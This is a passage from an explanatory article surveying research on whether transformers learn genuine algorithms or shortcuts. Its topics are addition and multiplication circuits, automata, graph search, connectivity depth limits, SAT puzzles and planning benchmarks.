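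Later studies of Llama models support this combined picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track a sum's last digit, its tens digit, or whether the sum is even. In the same model, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found one addition mechanism used for several tasks, including calculations with months, weekdays and hours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this mechanism as several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, that are unambiguous only in combination.

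Adding digit by digit also requires the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when large language models add several numbers, their activations group by the digit about to be written and, within each group, separate by the incoming carry. The models therefore have some information about the carry, but this grouping doesn't show whether they calculate it exactly or estimate it.

### One network that multiplies and one that does not

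*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) explains the results on multiplying four-digit numbers that the University of Chicago had summarized. The researchers trained two networks from scratch, each with two layers and four attention heads per layer, on the same 80,800 products with the digits reversed. One network was trained only on questions and answers. It got about 1% of the products right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct, and longer training did not help.

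The other network's training text at first included written steps. For 12 × 34, these were the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408. In each round of training, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. After training, this network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

To produce the digit in place k, counting the units as place 0, a network has to combine several products and a carry. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the factors, it needs

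tₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from place k − 1.

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits carry to the next place. For 12 × 34, the tens place gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds place gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. A digit in the middle of a long product depends on many digits of both factors, some far away in the text.

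Several tests showed that only the successful network had learned these connections. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failing network, some factor digits did not affect the answer's middle digits as they should. A probe could also read tₖ much more accurately from the successful network than from the failing one.

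The successful network's attention heads form a kind of tree. At each position, a head in the first layer picks out a pair of digits and stores information about them there. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, these are the three pairs that belong to that place and the pairs from lower places that determine the carry. The network represents the digits as a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other, which again amounts to a set of rotations. Bai and colleagues describe their reconstruction as partial.

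The failing network learned the first two digits and the last digit of the answer, then the third, but never the middle four. It had settled into a state from which small changes to its weights no longer led to improvement. To get it out of this state, Bai and colleagues added a second objective to the training:

total error = error in predicting tokens + λ × error in predicting tₖ,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. A weighted sum of an attention head's output has to predict tₖ, which gives training a direct reason to collect the right digits. With this addition, a two-layer network got 99% of products right, and it formed a similar tree.

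Both the written steps and the second objective gave the network intermediate values that people had chosen, so neither method shows that a transformer can discover multiplication from answers alone. The tree stores particular pairs at particular positions. Longer factors would require pairs that the network has nowhere to store, so it would probably fail on them even though it multiplies four-digit factors perfectly.

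The format of the text can also lead a network to represent carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication network that represents the incoming carry at the space before each digit of the answer. According to the paper, this is consistent with the partial rules in large language models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

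### Is the distance between digits to blame?

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation that multiplication is hard because it connects distant digits. Wei, whose network added million-digit numbers, argues that the digits are far apart only because people write numbers in a line. Wei instead lays out the multiplication of two binary numbers as a grid, in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. For 3 times 3, which is 11 times 11 in binary, all four cells hold a 1. The diagonals add up to 1, 2 and 1, and carrying turns these into 1001, which is 9. Moving values along the diagonals and passing on carries involves only neighboring cells.

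A network with 321 weights, which repeatedly applies one local rule to every cell, learned multiplication from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. It then got every tested product right, with factors of up to 4,096 binary digits.

The result shows that multiplication can proceed entirely by local steps. It is weaker evidence that the line layout caused the transformers' failure, because transformers also failed on the grid. They learned the single step perfectly but made errors when repeating it on larger grids. Wei attributes these errors to attention that changes with grid size, and argues that layout and architecture cannot be separated.

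The grid also makes the task easier because it contains every product of two digits before the network starts, leaving only the additions. During training, the network received the correct next state for many intermediate states, while Bai and colleagues' failing network received only answers. Carrying is also simpler in binary than in decimal.

Bai and colleagues' successful networks received their numbers in a single line, so that layout does not prevent a transformer from learning to multiply at a fixed length. Wei is right that multiplication is not inherently too hard for small networks. But in any layout, the highest digits of a product can depend on the lowest digits of the factors. This distance is a difficulty for a two-layer transformer, even if it isn't one for every method, because the transformer has to move the information in two steps, while Wei's network passes it along in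 thousands of short ones.

### Exact up to a certain length

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines how a network with few layers can reproduce a long step-by-step process. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. One example is a light switch that flips on each 1 and stays as it is on each 0, so its final state shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Following the switch symbol by symbol through 100 symbols takes 100 steps, many more than the network has layers.

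But the network can combine the effects of neighboring symbols in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, which takes only seven rounds for 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can reproduce every automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and many automata with a fixed number. For the switch, attention can count all the 1s at once, and neurons then determine whether the count is odd or even.

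Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. The word usually means a rule that depends on coincidences in the training data, as in the network that told stars from moons by their position. Their theoretical shortcuts don't depend on such coincidences and are right for every string up to the chosen length, so in the sense used here they are learned algorithms with a length limit.

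In the experiments, transformers with up to 16 layers trained on strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new strings. Training covered at most a million strings, a tiny fraction of those possible, so the networks could not have memorized the answers.

For the switch, training strings contained 0s and 1s in roughly equal numbers, so strings with, say, eighty 1s were very rare. A network may be able to count eighty 1s without having learned that 80 is even. Accuracy dropped on strings with unusual shares of 1s, even though they were no longer than the training strings, and dropped sharply on longer strings. Liu and colleagues did not reconstruct the whole circuit, but the failures at rare counts are what we would expect if the networks counted the 1s and had learned which counts are even only for the common ones.

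Transformers that wrote down the state after each symbol, with attention biased toward recent tokens, remained perfectly accurate on both kinds of test. They did not need to keep a count, because the next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol.

### Rules inside algorithms

The table compares what researchers found inside these networks with how well the networks generalized.

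| Network | Evidence about the procedure | New problems within the trained range | Larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, modular addition | Five rotations, confirmed by replacement and removal | Nearly all correct | None exist |
| Bai and colleagues, steps gradually removed | Stored pairs of digits | 100% | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, switch without written states | Probably a count, then odd or even | Over 99% | Sharp drop |
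| Liu and colleagues, switch with written states | One state after another | 100% | 100% |
| Wei, grid | One local rule, which training supplied | 100% | 100% |

An algorithm can consist of a set of rules, and column addition, for example, relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums. In Nanda and colleagues' network, each rotation is a partial rule that leaves several answers nearly tied, and the network gets an exact answer only by combining them. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found combine in a similar way, but sometimes give the right answer too little support. A set of rules is a learned algorithm if it gives the right answer to every problem within its limits, however simple the individual rules are.

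Neither label predicts how a network will do on longer problems. Two networks can both be exact at the trained length, yet one may fail at the next length while the other stays correct for thousands of digits. A more useful question is what a longer problem would require of the circuit. A circuit that stores pairs needs new places to store them, one that counts must handle new counts, and one that estimates the size of a sum needs a more precise estimate. A circuit that repeats one local step needs only more repetitions.

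## Does a network that has learned to search still fail on deeper problems?

Finding a route through a graph usually requires search, unlike addition and multiplication. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some of them. At a vertex with several outgoing links, a solver has to find out which one leads to the goal. Small transformers can learn this task, so researchers can study the inside of a network that searches to find out why it fails when the goal is farther away.

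### Looking ahead

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave transformers a shuffled list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and asked for the next vertex on a route to the goal. The network had to answer in a single forward pass. Simple proofs have the same structure, as in one of their examples:

- mammal → has fur → sheds
- mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver
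- bird → warm-blooded

To prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver, the solver has to choose between "has fur" and "warm-blooded". Nothing one step from the start favors either. Two steps from the start, only the second has led to shivering, so this problem has a lookahead of 2. Lookahead is the number of steps that a solver must explore from the start before it can know the right first step. If |P| is the length of the route to the goal and |S| the length of the longest path from the start that otherwise avoids that route, then

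lookahead = min(|P|, |S|).

The minimum is included because a solver can find the answer by elimination once it has followed every wrong path to its end. In a chain without branches, there is only one possible first step, no matter how far away the goal is.

Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer networks on 883 million problems each, with up to 41 vertices per graph. The networks differed in the kind of graph they trained on.

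| Training graphs | How the links are arranged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve | At random | Low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5 |
| Star | Several chains leading out from the start | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naïve ones |
| Balanced | Every lookahead up to 20 equally common | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |

Random graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger lookaheads are exponentially less likely, so few of the first network's training examples required a deep search. The balanced graphs also contain extra links that keep simple rules from working, such as identifying the start as the only vertex with no incoming link. All three networks had the same architecture, so the first network's poor results came from its training data and not from a limit of the architecture.

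### Merging paths

To find out how the trained networks solved the task, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered vertex names and positions in the input to see what each important attention step depended on.

They found that the networks search from every vertex at once. The activations at each vertex store the set of other vertices that lead to it (or, in some networks, the set it leads to). In each layer, the vertex copies the set stored at a vertex on the edge of its own set and merges the two. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, vertices in the first four layers mostly copied from 1, 1, 2 and 4 steps back. The table applies these distances to a route of nine vertices, A → B → … → I, and tracks the set stored at I.

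| Layer | I copies the record of | Vertices now known to lead to I | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | 1 |
| 2 | H | G, H | 2 |
| 3 | G | E to H | 4 |
| 4 | E | A to H | 8 |

In layer 3, vertex I's record gains E and F from G's record. All the other vertices' records are updated in the same way at the same time, so E's record already contains A to D when it is merged into I's. With ideal merging, a record covers a distance of 2^(ℓ−1) after ℓ layers, or 16 after five layers and 32 after six. The network explores dead ends as well as the right route and picks the first step that connects with the goal, so it fits the definition of search used here.

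Saparov and colleagues analyzed 2,000 problems. They counted a problem as explained only if an unbroken series of merges carried information from every vertex on the route to the position where the network gives its answer. Path merging explained almost all problems for the trained networks, and they did not find it in an untrained network using the same method. The method does not rule out that the trained networks also use other rules on some problems.

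### A search that stops at fourteen

Another network was trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12. It was nearly perfect in that range and also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing deeper. The analysis found path merging in this network too, although its scores alone might suggest that it had matched patterns.

The network had enough layers to search deeper, since the same architecture handled lookaheads up to 20 after training on them. Saparov and colleagues attribute the failure to merges that were shorter than they could have been. Suppose that after four layers every vertex has a record that goes back 8 steps. Copying from the vertex 8 steps back extends the record to 16 steps, while copying from only 6 steps back extends it to 14. Both are enough for a lookahead of 12, so training did not favor the longer merge, and the network learned to search only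 to about the depth that training required.

A network can also combine a search with a guess. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network to find the path from the root of a 16-vertex tree to one of its end points. It got 99.7% of 15,000 new trees right. The network starts at the goal and climbs one level of the tree in each layer after the first, so it can cover up to five steps. For longer paths, it also climbs from other vertices in parallel and joins the pieces. If that is not enough, it checks which of the possible next vertices are dead ends and uses that to guess the next step.

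To test the climbing mechanism, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with the output the same head produced on another tree, which had the same vertex at the relevant height above the goal. On paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before. On longer paths, replacing the outputs of the last two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those layers were doing something other than climbing. Whether this network searches or uses a shortcut therefore depends on the length of the path.

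### Larger graphs are harder to learn

Saparov and colleagues also found that networks had more trouble learning to search as the graphs grew. They trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. On the largest graphs, hardly any mastered even the training problems. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, larger networks did not reliably need less training, and switching to rotary position embeddings made no difference.

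These networks never learned the task, so we can't use their results to judge how a learned search generalizes. The results do give some reason to doubt that making models larger is enough for them to learn deep search. Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models, or training that moves gradually from easy to hard problems, would do better.

### Two chains and a limit of 3ᴸ

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, tested whether networks can identify every pair of vertices connected by a route in graphs whose links run both ways. The network receives a table of each vertex's neighbors and has to produce a table of all connected pairs. A single wrong entry makes the answer wrong.

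A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 vertices got nearly all new random graphs right. It got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices. It also failed on two separate groups of ten in which every vertex was linked to every other vertex in its group. Connected vertices in those graphs are only one step apart, so depth cannot explain this failure.

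To find out what two layers can do, Ye and colleagues studied a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output next to the earlier ones instead of adding them together. Suppose every vertex has a record of all vertices within m steps. The records of two vertices overlap if they are at most 2m steps apart, and attention can detect the overlap. Each vertex can then copy the other's record, which extends another m steps, so its own record now covers 3m. The input already covers one step, so L layers cover 3ᴸ steps:

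- two layers: 3² = 9 steps
- three layers: 3³ = 27 steps.

The two ends of a ten-vertex chain are 9 steps apart, just within the reach of two layers.

Ye and colleagues prove that 3ᴸ is also the maximum distance their simplified transformer can handle with L layers and no negative weights. For any such weights, the network fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1. In the proof, if a layer ever links two unconnected vertices by mistake, the same mistake occurs in some graph that also contains a long path. If no layer does, information cannot spread farther than 3ᴸ steps. In experiments with unrestricted weights, two- and three-layer networks were more than 99% accurate up to distances of 9 and 27, respectively, and unreliable beyond them. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

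Other designs may have different limits, but every transformer probably has one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, note that, under common conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve connectivity in a single pass for graphs of every size. They also prove that 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough for graphs of size n, so doubling the size takes only two more layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, show that the number of layers probably must grow with the logarithm of the distance, unless the network's width grows almost as fast as the distance itself. Their proof relies on a conjecture about how hard it is for parallel computers to tell one large ring from two rings of half the size.

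### Counting links instead of following them

Ye and colleagues explain the failure on the two chains by splitting the weights of the simplified network into two parts. If relabeling the vertices makes no difference to the computation, which is approximately true after training, each block of weights has the form

aI + bJ,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J is a matrix of ones. The first part combines information only between vertices whose records overlap, so it follows routes. The second adds up information from all vertices regardless of the links between them. This amounts to counting how many links each vertex has and treating two vertices as connected if both have many.

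Counting links works fairly well on random graphs, because vertices with many links usually belong to the same large cluster. It fails when a graph consists of two separate groups, each fully linked, because every vertex has many links and the rule treats the two groups as connected.

The training data determine whether the network relies mainly on following routes or on counting links. Following routes cannot detect a connection between vertices farther apart than 3ᴸ, so the network can reduce its error on those pairs only by relying more on link counts. Unconnected pairs have the opposite effect, because link counting produces false connections between them. If too many training graphs exceed the network's capacity, the network continues to count links.

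Leaving those graphs, the hardest ones, out of training improved generalization. When Ye and colleagues trained the ordinary two-layer transformer only on graphs with distances of at most 9, it solved the two chains and did better on the fully linked groups. But training only on graphs that are too easy also hurts generalization. A one-layer network, which has a capacity of 3, was trained only on distances up to 2 and worked at distance 2 but failed at 3. Training right up to the capacity worked best.

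Some rules answer connectivity questions exactly without search. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained each transformer on questions about one fixed graph, without listing its links in the input. In a grid whose links run only right or up, one vertex leads to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. A network could therefore answer correctly at any distance by comparing coordinates, so success on distant pairs would not prove that it searches. The transformers learned such grids well but struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, which have no coordinates of this kind.

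### Within capacity and beyond it

These results help to interpret a failure on a deeper graph. A two-layer network has too few layers to connect vertices ten steps apart, just as the adder had room for only 20 columns, so this failure isn't evidence that it learned a shortcut. If the same network wrongly reports a connection between two separate groups, each fully linked internally, it had more than enough layers for the problem, and a rule such as counting links is the more likely explanation.

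But a failure within the architecture's capacity does not prove that the network learned a shortcut. The network that stopped at a lookahead of 14 and the one-layer network trained on distances up to 2 both failed within capacity. A learned search circuit may reach less far than the number of layers allows. Accuracy by distance gives some evidence of whether this has happened, because link counting can go wrong at any distance, whereas a search with a short reach should be reliable up to some distance and fail beyond it. However, a rule that works only for nearby goals could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that the network learned to search.

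A more direct test is to give the same network more computation. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified transformer that applies one block of weights three times, using graphs made of separate four-vertex paths. With the weights frozen, the network failed on two separate paths of 16 vertices when it ran three loops, but got every pair of vertices right when it ran six.

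Each loop triples the number of steps over which information has spread, to 27 after three loops and 729 after six. The ends of a 16-vertex path are 15 steps apart, so some information had already arrived after three loops. But it spreads gradually, and the signal between distant vertices was still too weak to cross the threshold for "connected". The weights and the test problem stayed the same, so the failure with three loops came from too little computation, not from the lack of a general procedure.

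A learned procedure can fail by running too long as well as by stopping too early. Training at a fixed depth leaves the network with a slight bias toward treating all vertices as connected, and each loop strengthens that bias. With more than six loops, the network began to treat the separate paths as connected.

Wrong answers can also show that a search stopped too early. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star graphs, in which several equally long chains lead out from the start, one of which ends at the goal. A model that works backward from the goal but stops too early should name a vertex on the right chain that is too far from the start. Wrong guesses among the start's neighbors would instead be on the other chains. When a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B was given deeper graphs than it had trained on, 95% of its errors were vertices on the right chain but too far from the start.

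Xu and colleagues trained each model at a single depth and rewarded only the final answer. With this training, a small transformer learned to search three steps ahead but not four, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five but not six. GPT-5.4, with solved examples in its prompt and its chain of thought switched off, reached seven. "Reached" means only that accuracy was detectably better than chance. Models trained on shallower graphs could do better than chance at up to eight steps, but training directly on six, seven or eight steps never worked, so the models could carry out deeper searches than they could discover from final answers alone. Saparov and colleagues' small networks may have learned much deeper searches because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones.

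### What written steps change

A model that writes out its steps can carry out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to the last vertex with an untried link. For Alice, it might write "mammal, has fur, sheds, has fur, mammal, warm-blooded, can shiver." Each pass has to find only the next vertex, however deep the graph is.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are enough to search any directed graph with N vertices. The first layer copies information from the preceding token, so that each link's end point also carries its starting point. In the second layer, one attention head finds the vertices that the current vertex leads to and cancels those already visited. Another head finds the vertex to go back to and gives it a lower score, so the network turns back only when the current vertex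 leads to no unvisited ones. On dense graphs, a single layer can do this only if its size, measured as heads × width × precision, grows at least as fast as N², whereas growth proportional to N log N is enough with two layers.

More layers let the network look ahead before each move. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 2 steps for three layers and 9 for six. As in path merging, the lookahead grows exponentially with the number of layers. When a problem exceeds that lookahead, a network that must answer at once gives a wrong answer or guesses, whereas Ma and Sojoudi's network falls back on ordinary depth-first search and still finds the goal, though it may take a longer route.

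Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer search. The training data contained a single small graph with its vertices relabeled in every possible way, and the trained network generalizes to every directed graph with the same number of vertices, including much deeper ones. However, they fixed the first layer and much of the second in advance, so training had to find only where the two heads should attend. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that training on trees of depths 1 and 2 is enough to learn a depth-first search that works on deeper trees.

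Written steps also make the search easier to learn in practice. Xu and colleagues' models, which wrote out the path backward from the goal, learned to handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues had less success when they trained whole networks to write depth-first searches. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, but learning became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more computation to learn the task. In another format, the network first chose a visited vertex with an untried link and then named the new vertex at the other end. On large graphs it did well at choosing but poorly at naming, even though naming requires only finding a link in the list.

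Reasoning models make a similar mistake. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and required the complete route. The models handled much larger lookaheads than their counterparts without long chains of thought, but their accuracy dropped abruptly at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and sooner on graphs with more branches. They rarely reached their token limits. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that no route existed, it had overlooked a listed link partway along the route in 15 and a link from the starting point in 5. After missing the link, it usually followed the wrong branch correctly.

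Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do not generalize beyond the complexity typical of their training data. Another of their results suggests a narrower explanation. Accuracy also fell on long chains without branches, which require no search, when the prompt listed the links in shuffled order, but it was nearly perfect when the links were listed in the order of travel. Both versions need the same number of steps, so the models' trouble on these chains was finding the next link in a long, shuffled list.

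## Can harder problems of the same size separate search from pattern matching?

A puzzle with a short solution can be harder than one with a long solution. A Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, but a known rule determines each one. A logic puzzle about five houses, with five details to fill in for each, has only 25 blanks, but there are about 25 billion ways to fill them and no simple rule for where to begin. If researchers keep a problem's size fixed and change only how much search it needs, answer length can't explain a drop in accuracy.

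### Three variables and seven clauses

The standard test of this kind is 3-SAT, the form of Boolean satisfiability in which each condition on the true-or-false variables, called a clause, has three parts and holds if at least one part is true:

1. A or B or C
2. A or B or not C
3. A or not B or C
4. A or not B or not C

A is in every clause and never negated, so setting it to true solves the formula at a glance. Three more clauses block that shortcut:

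5. not A or B or C
6. not A or B or not C
7. not A or not B or C

Suppose the solver sets A to true and B to false. Clause 5 then requires C to be true and clause 6 requires it to be false, so the solver has to go back and set B to true. Clause 7 then makes C true. Each clause rules out a different one of the eight possible settings, so seven clauses leave one solution. An eighth clause, "not A or not B or not C", would leave none.

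Each clause rules out an eighth of all settings, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. Nearly every formula has many solutions when there are few clauses per variable, and contradictions turn up quickly when there are many. Large random formulas go from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.267 clauses per variable. SAT solvers, programs written for such problems, take longest near this ratio because rules of thumb no longer help much and the solver has to search through possible settings.

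*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on random logical formulas with up to ten variables. One version presented the formula as a choice of dishes for a group, in which each guest wants at least one dish they like ordered or one they dislike left out. The models had to find a solution or report that none exists. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well when the ratio of clauses to variables was low or high, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region in between. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also struggled there, but was still more accurate in the hard region than the others were in the easy ones.

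The dip alone is ambiguous, because a model that never searches could produce it with two simple rules. The first is to guess a random setting when there are few clauses per variable. With ten variables, a random setting solves a formula with ten clauses 26% of the time, but one with 43 clauses only 0.3% of the time. The second is to answer "none" when there are many clauses per variable, because hardly any of those formulas have a solution. Neither rule works as well at ratios in between, so the dip appears there.

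A model that really searched would also lose accuracy in the hard region, because the search takes more steps there and the model may run out of tokens or make a mistake. Ten variables have 1,024 settings, and a random setting satisfies about seven clauses before it fails one. At four tokens per clause check, testing every setting would use up R1's limit of 32,000 tokens. Backtracking takes far fewer checks, but the token limit still matters.

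Comparing accuracy with the share of a formula's settings that are correct separates the two explanations better. The other models did better when that share was larger, as we would expect if they were guessing, but R1's accuracy hardly depended on it.

### Formulas that look alike

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) removed the cue that the ratio provides. It took unsolvable formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0 and made small edits to each, such as negating one part of a clause, until it became solvable. A model got credit only if it judged both the original and the edited formula correctly, so always answering "solvable" would score zero and tossing a coin would score 25% on average. Most of the models without long chains of thought scored below 20% once the formulas had 25 variables.

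GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50. Only about a fifth of its runs with 50 variables finished in time, so the 35% presumably covers just those. GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables on 2-SAT, an easier problem that has two-part clauses and a fast solution method, so the number of variables alone doesn't explain its decline. The timeouts are consistent with a search that takes too long, but some of the runs that finished gave wrong answers.

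Problems that are hard for a solver may not be hard for a language model. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, built unsolvable formulas that had almost the same ratio but required very different amounts of work from a solver. Each formula describes a network whose links are on or off, and specifies whether the number of active links at each point must be odd or even. Each active link is counted at two points, so the counts must add up to an even number, but the formula requires an odd total. A solver that doesn't use this argument has to work through cases, which is manageable on a ladder-shaped network but exponentially hard on a network whose parts are all closely connected. With 60 variables, the solver hit 51 times as many contradictions on the closely connected network as on the ladder.

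The language models' accuracy did not track the solver's work. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were 20 and 17 points more accurate on the ladders, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. However, the models were given only formulas with 12 to 30 variables. Up to 24 variables, the solver's work differed by a factor of only about 3.5, so the experiment is a weaker test of the models than the factor of 51 suggests.

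Verma's second experiment is more informative. Pigeonhole formulas describe the impossible task of giving each pigeon its own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five of the formulas Verma tested in their standard form. When Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the clauses, its accuracy fell to 6.7%. These changes don't affect the length of the shortest proof that no solution exists, so the model was probably responding to the familiar form of the text.

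### Logic grids

For *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 puzzles about people in a row of houses, like those in *Faith and Fate*. With N houses and M details for each, there are (N!)ᴹ ways to fill the grid. Two houses with six details each and six houses with two details each both make 12 cells, but the first grid has 64 possible arrangements and the second has 518,400. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that four models solved completely; for o1, Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs.

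| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92.1 | 95.7 | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 78.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Over 10 billion | 42.5 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The number of arrangements is a crude measure of difficulty, since a clue like "the tea drinker lives in house 3" eliminates many at once. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often a solver ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per contradiction, but its total number of hidden tokens leveled off above 30 contradictions.

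That looks like a search that grows with the problem until it reaches a limit, but puzzles that cause more contradictions also tend to be larger, and a model may write more simply because it has more to read. Verma's formulas control for size. The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on formulas that were hard for the solver and 9,998 on easy ones. On larger formulas with a larger budget, the difference reversed but was not statistically significant.

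Irrelevant clues can also make a puzzle harder for a model. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), they lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by about 15 points on puzzles of four houses with five details. These clues don't change the solution, so part of the model's difficulty is picking out the clues that matter.

As of June 2026, o3-mini had the best score on the public ZebraLogic leaderboard, at 91.7%. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) added 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten details. Four small open models solved at most 1.25% of these by themselves. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, used up its 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before answering.

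The same model solved 84.75% of the puzzles when it only had to translate the clues for a program that did the searching. It could revise its translation if the program found no solution or more than one. The model could evidently interpret most of the puzzles, but it could not complete the search within its budget.

Skaisgiris and colleagues also found that a version of Qwen3 trained to write long chains of thought scored 35.5% on the original puzzles, while one without this training scored 70.9%. They suspect that the long reasoning made its answers worse. A simpler explanation is that they allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer.

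### Planning with meaningless names

Renaming the parts of a problem is a stricter control, because it changes neither the problem's size nor the search it requires. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions with the conditions for using them. In Blocksworld, for example, researchers can replace "pick up" and "stack" with random strings and leave everything else unchanged.

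Early reasoning models depended heavily on the names used in a problem. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but 52.8% of those with disguised names. Its accuracy on a delivery task fell from 94% to 52%. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 37.3% of Blocksworld problems with random names, while a conventional planning program solved all 600.

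Newer models lose much less accuracy. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, and used a program to check every plan.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
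| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that it repeatedly recognized four of the eight kinds of renamed problem, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from their structure alone. But recognition can't account for most of its success. According to Corrêa and colleagues' figures, renaming made it lose seven of 104 problems in the four kinds it recognized and seven of 141 in the four it did not.

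A model that searches could still do worse after renaming, because names can suggest which actions to try first, and without those hints it has to try more of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did write many more tokens on the renamed problems, sometimes up to its limit.

A high score doesn't prove that Gemini is searching, because some long planning problems need little search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works. In Spanner, where the actions repeat, it solved all 45 problems, while the conventional planner solved only 30. Sokoban requires more search because the player cannot pull a box back, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems and the planner solved 22.

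### Does written reasoning explore systematically?

One example proves that a formula has a solution, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every case, so a systematic searcher must keep track of what it has tried. Hazra and colleagues read R1's chains of thought on 3-SAT and found that it chose a variable by a known rule of thumb, followed the consequences and, when it hit a contradiction, went back to the choice that had caused it. GPT-4o set one variable after another and never went back.

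R1's search was incomplete, however. In one case it tried several branches, left part of the tree unexplored and declared a solvable formula unsolvable. It sometimes overlooked a clause, or treated a variable as still set after backtracking past that choice. Its search was less orderly on the menu version of the same problem.

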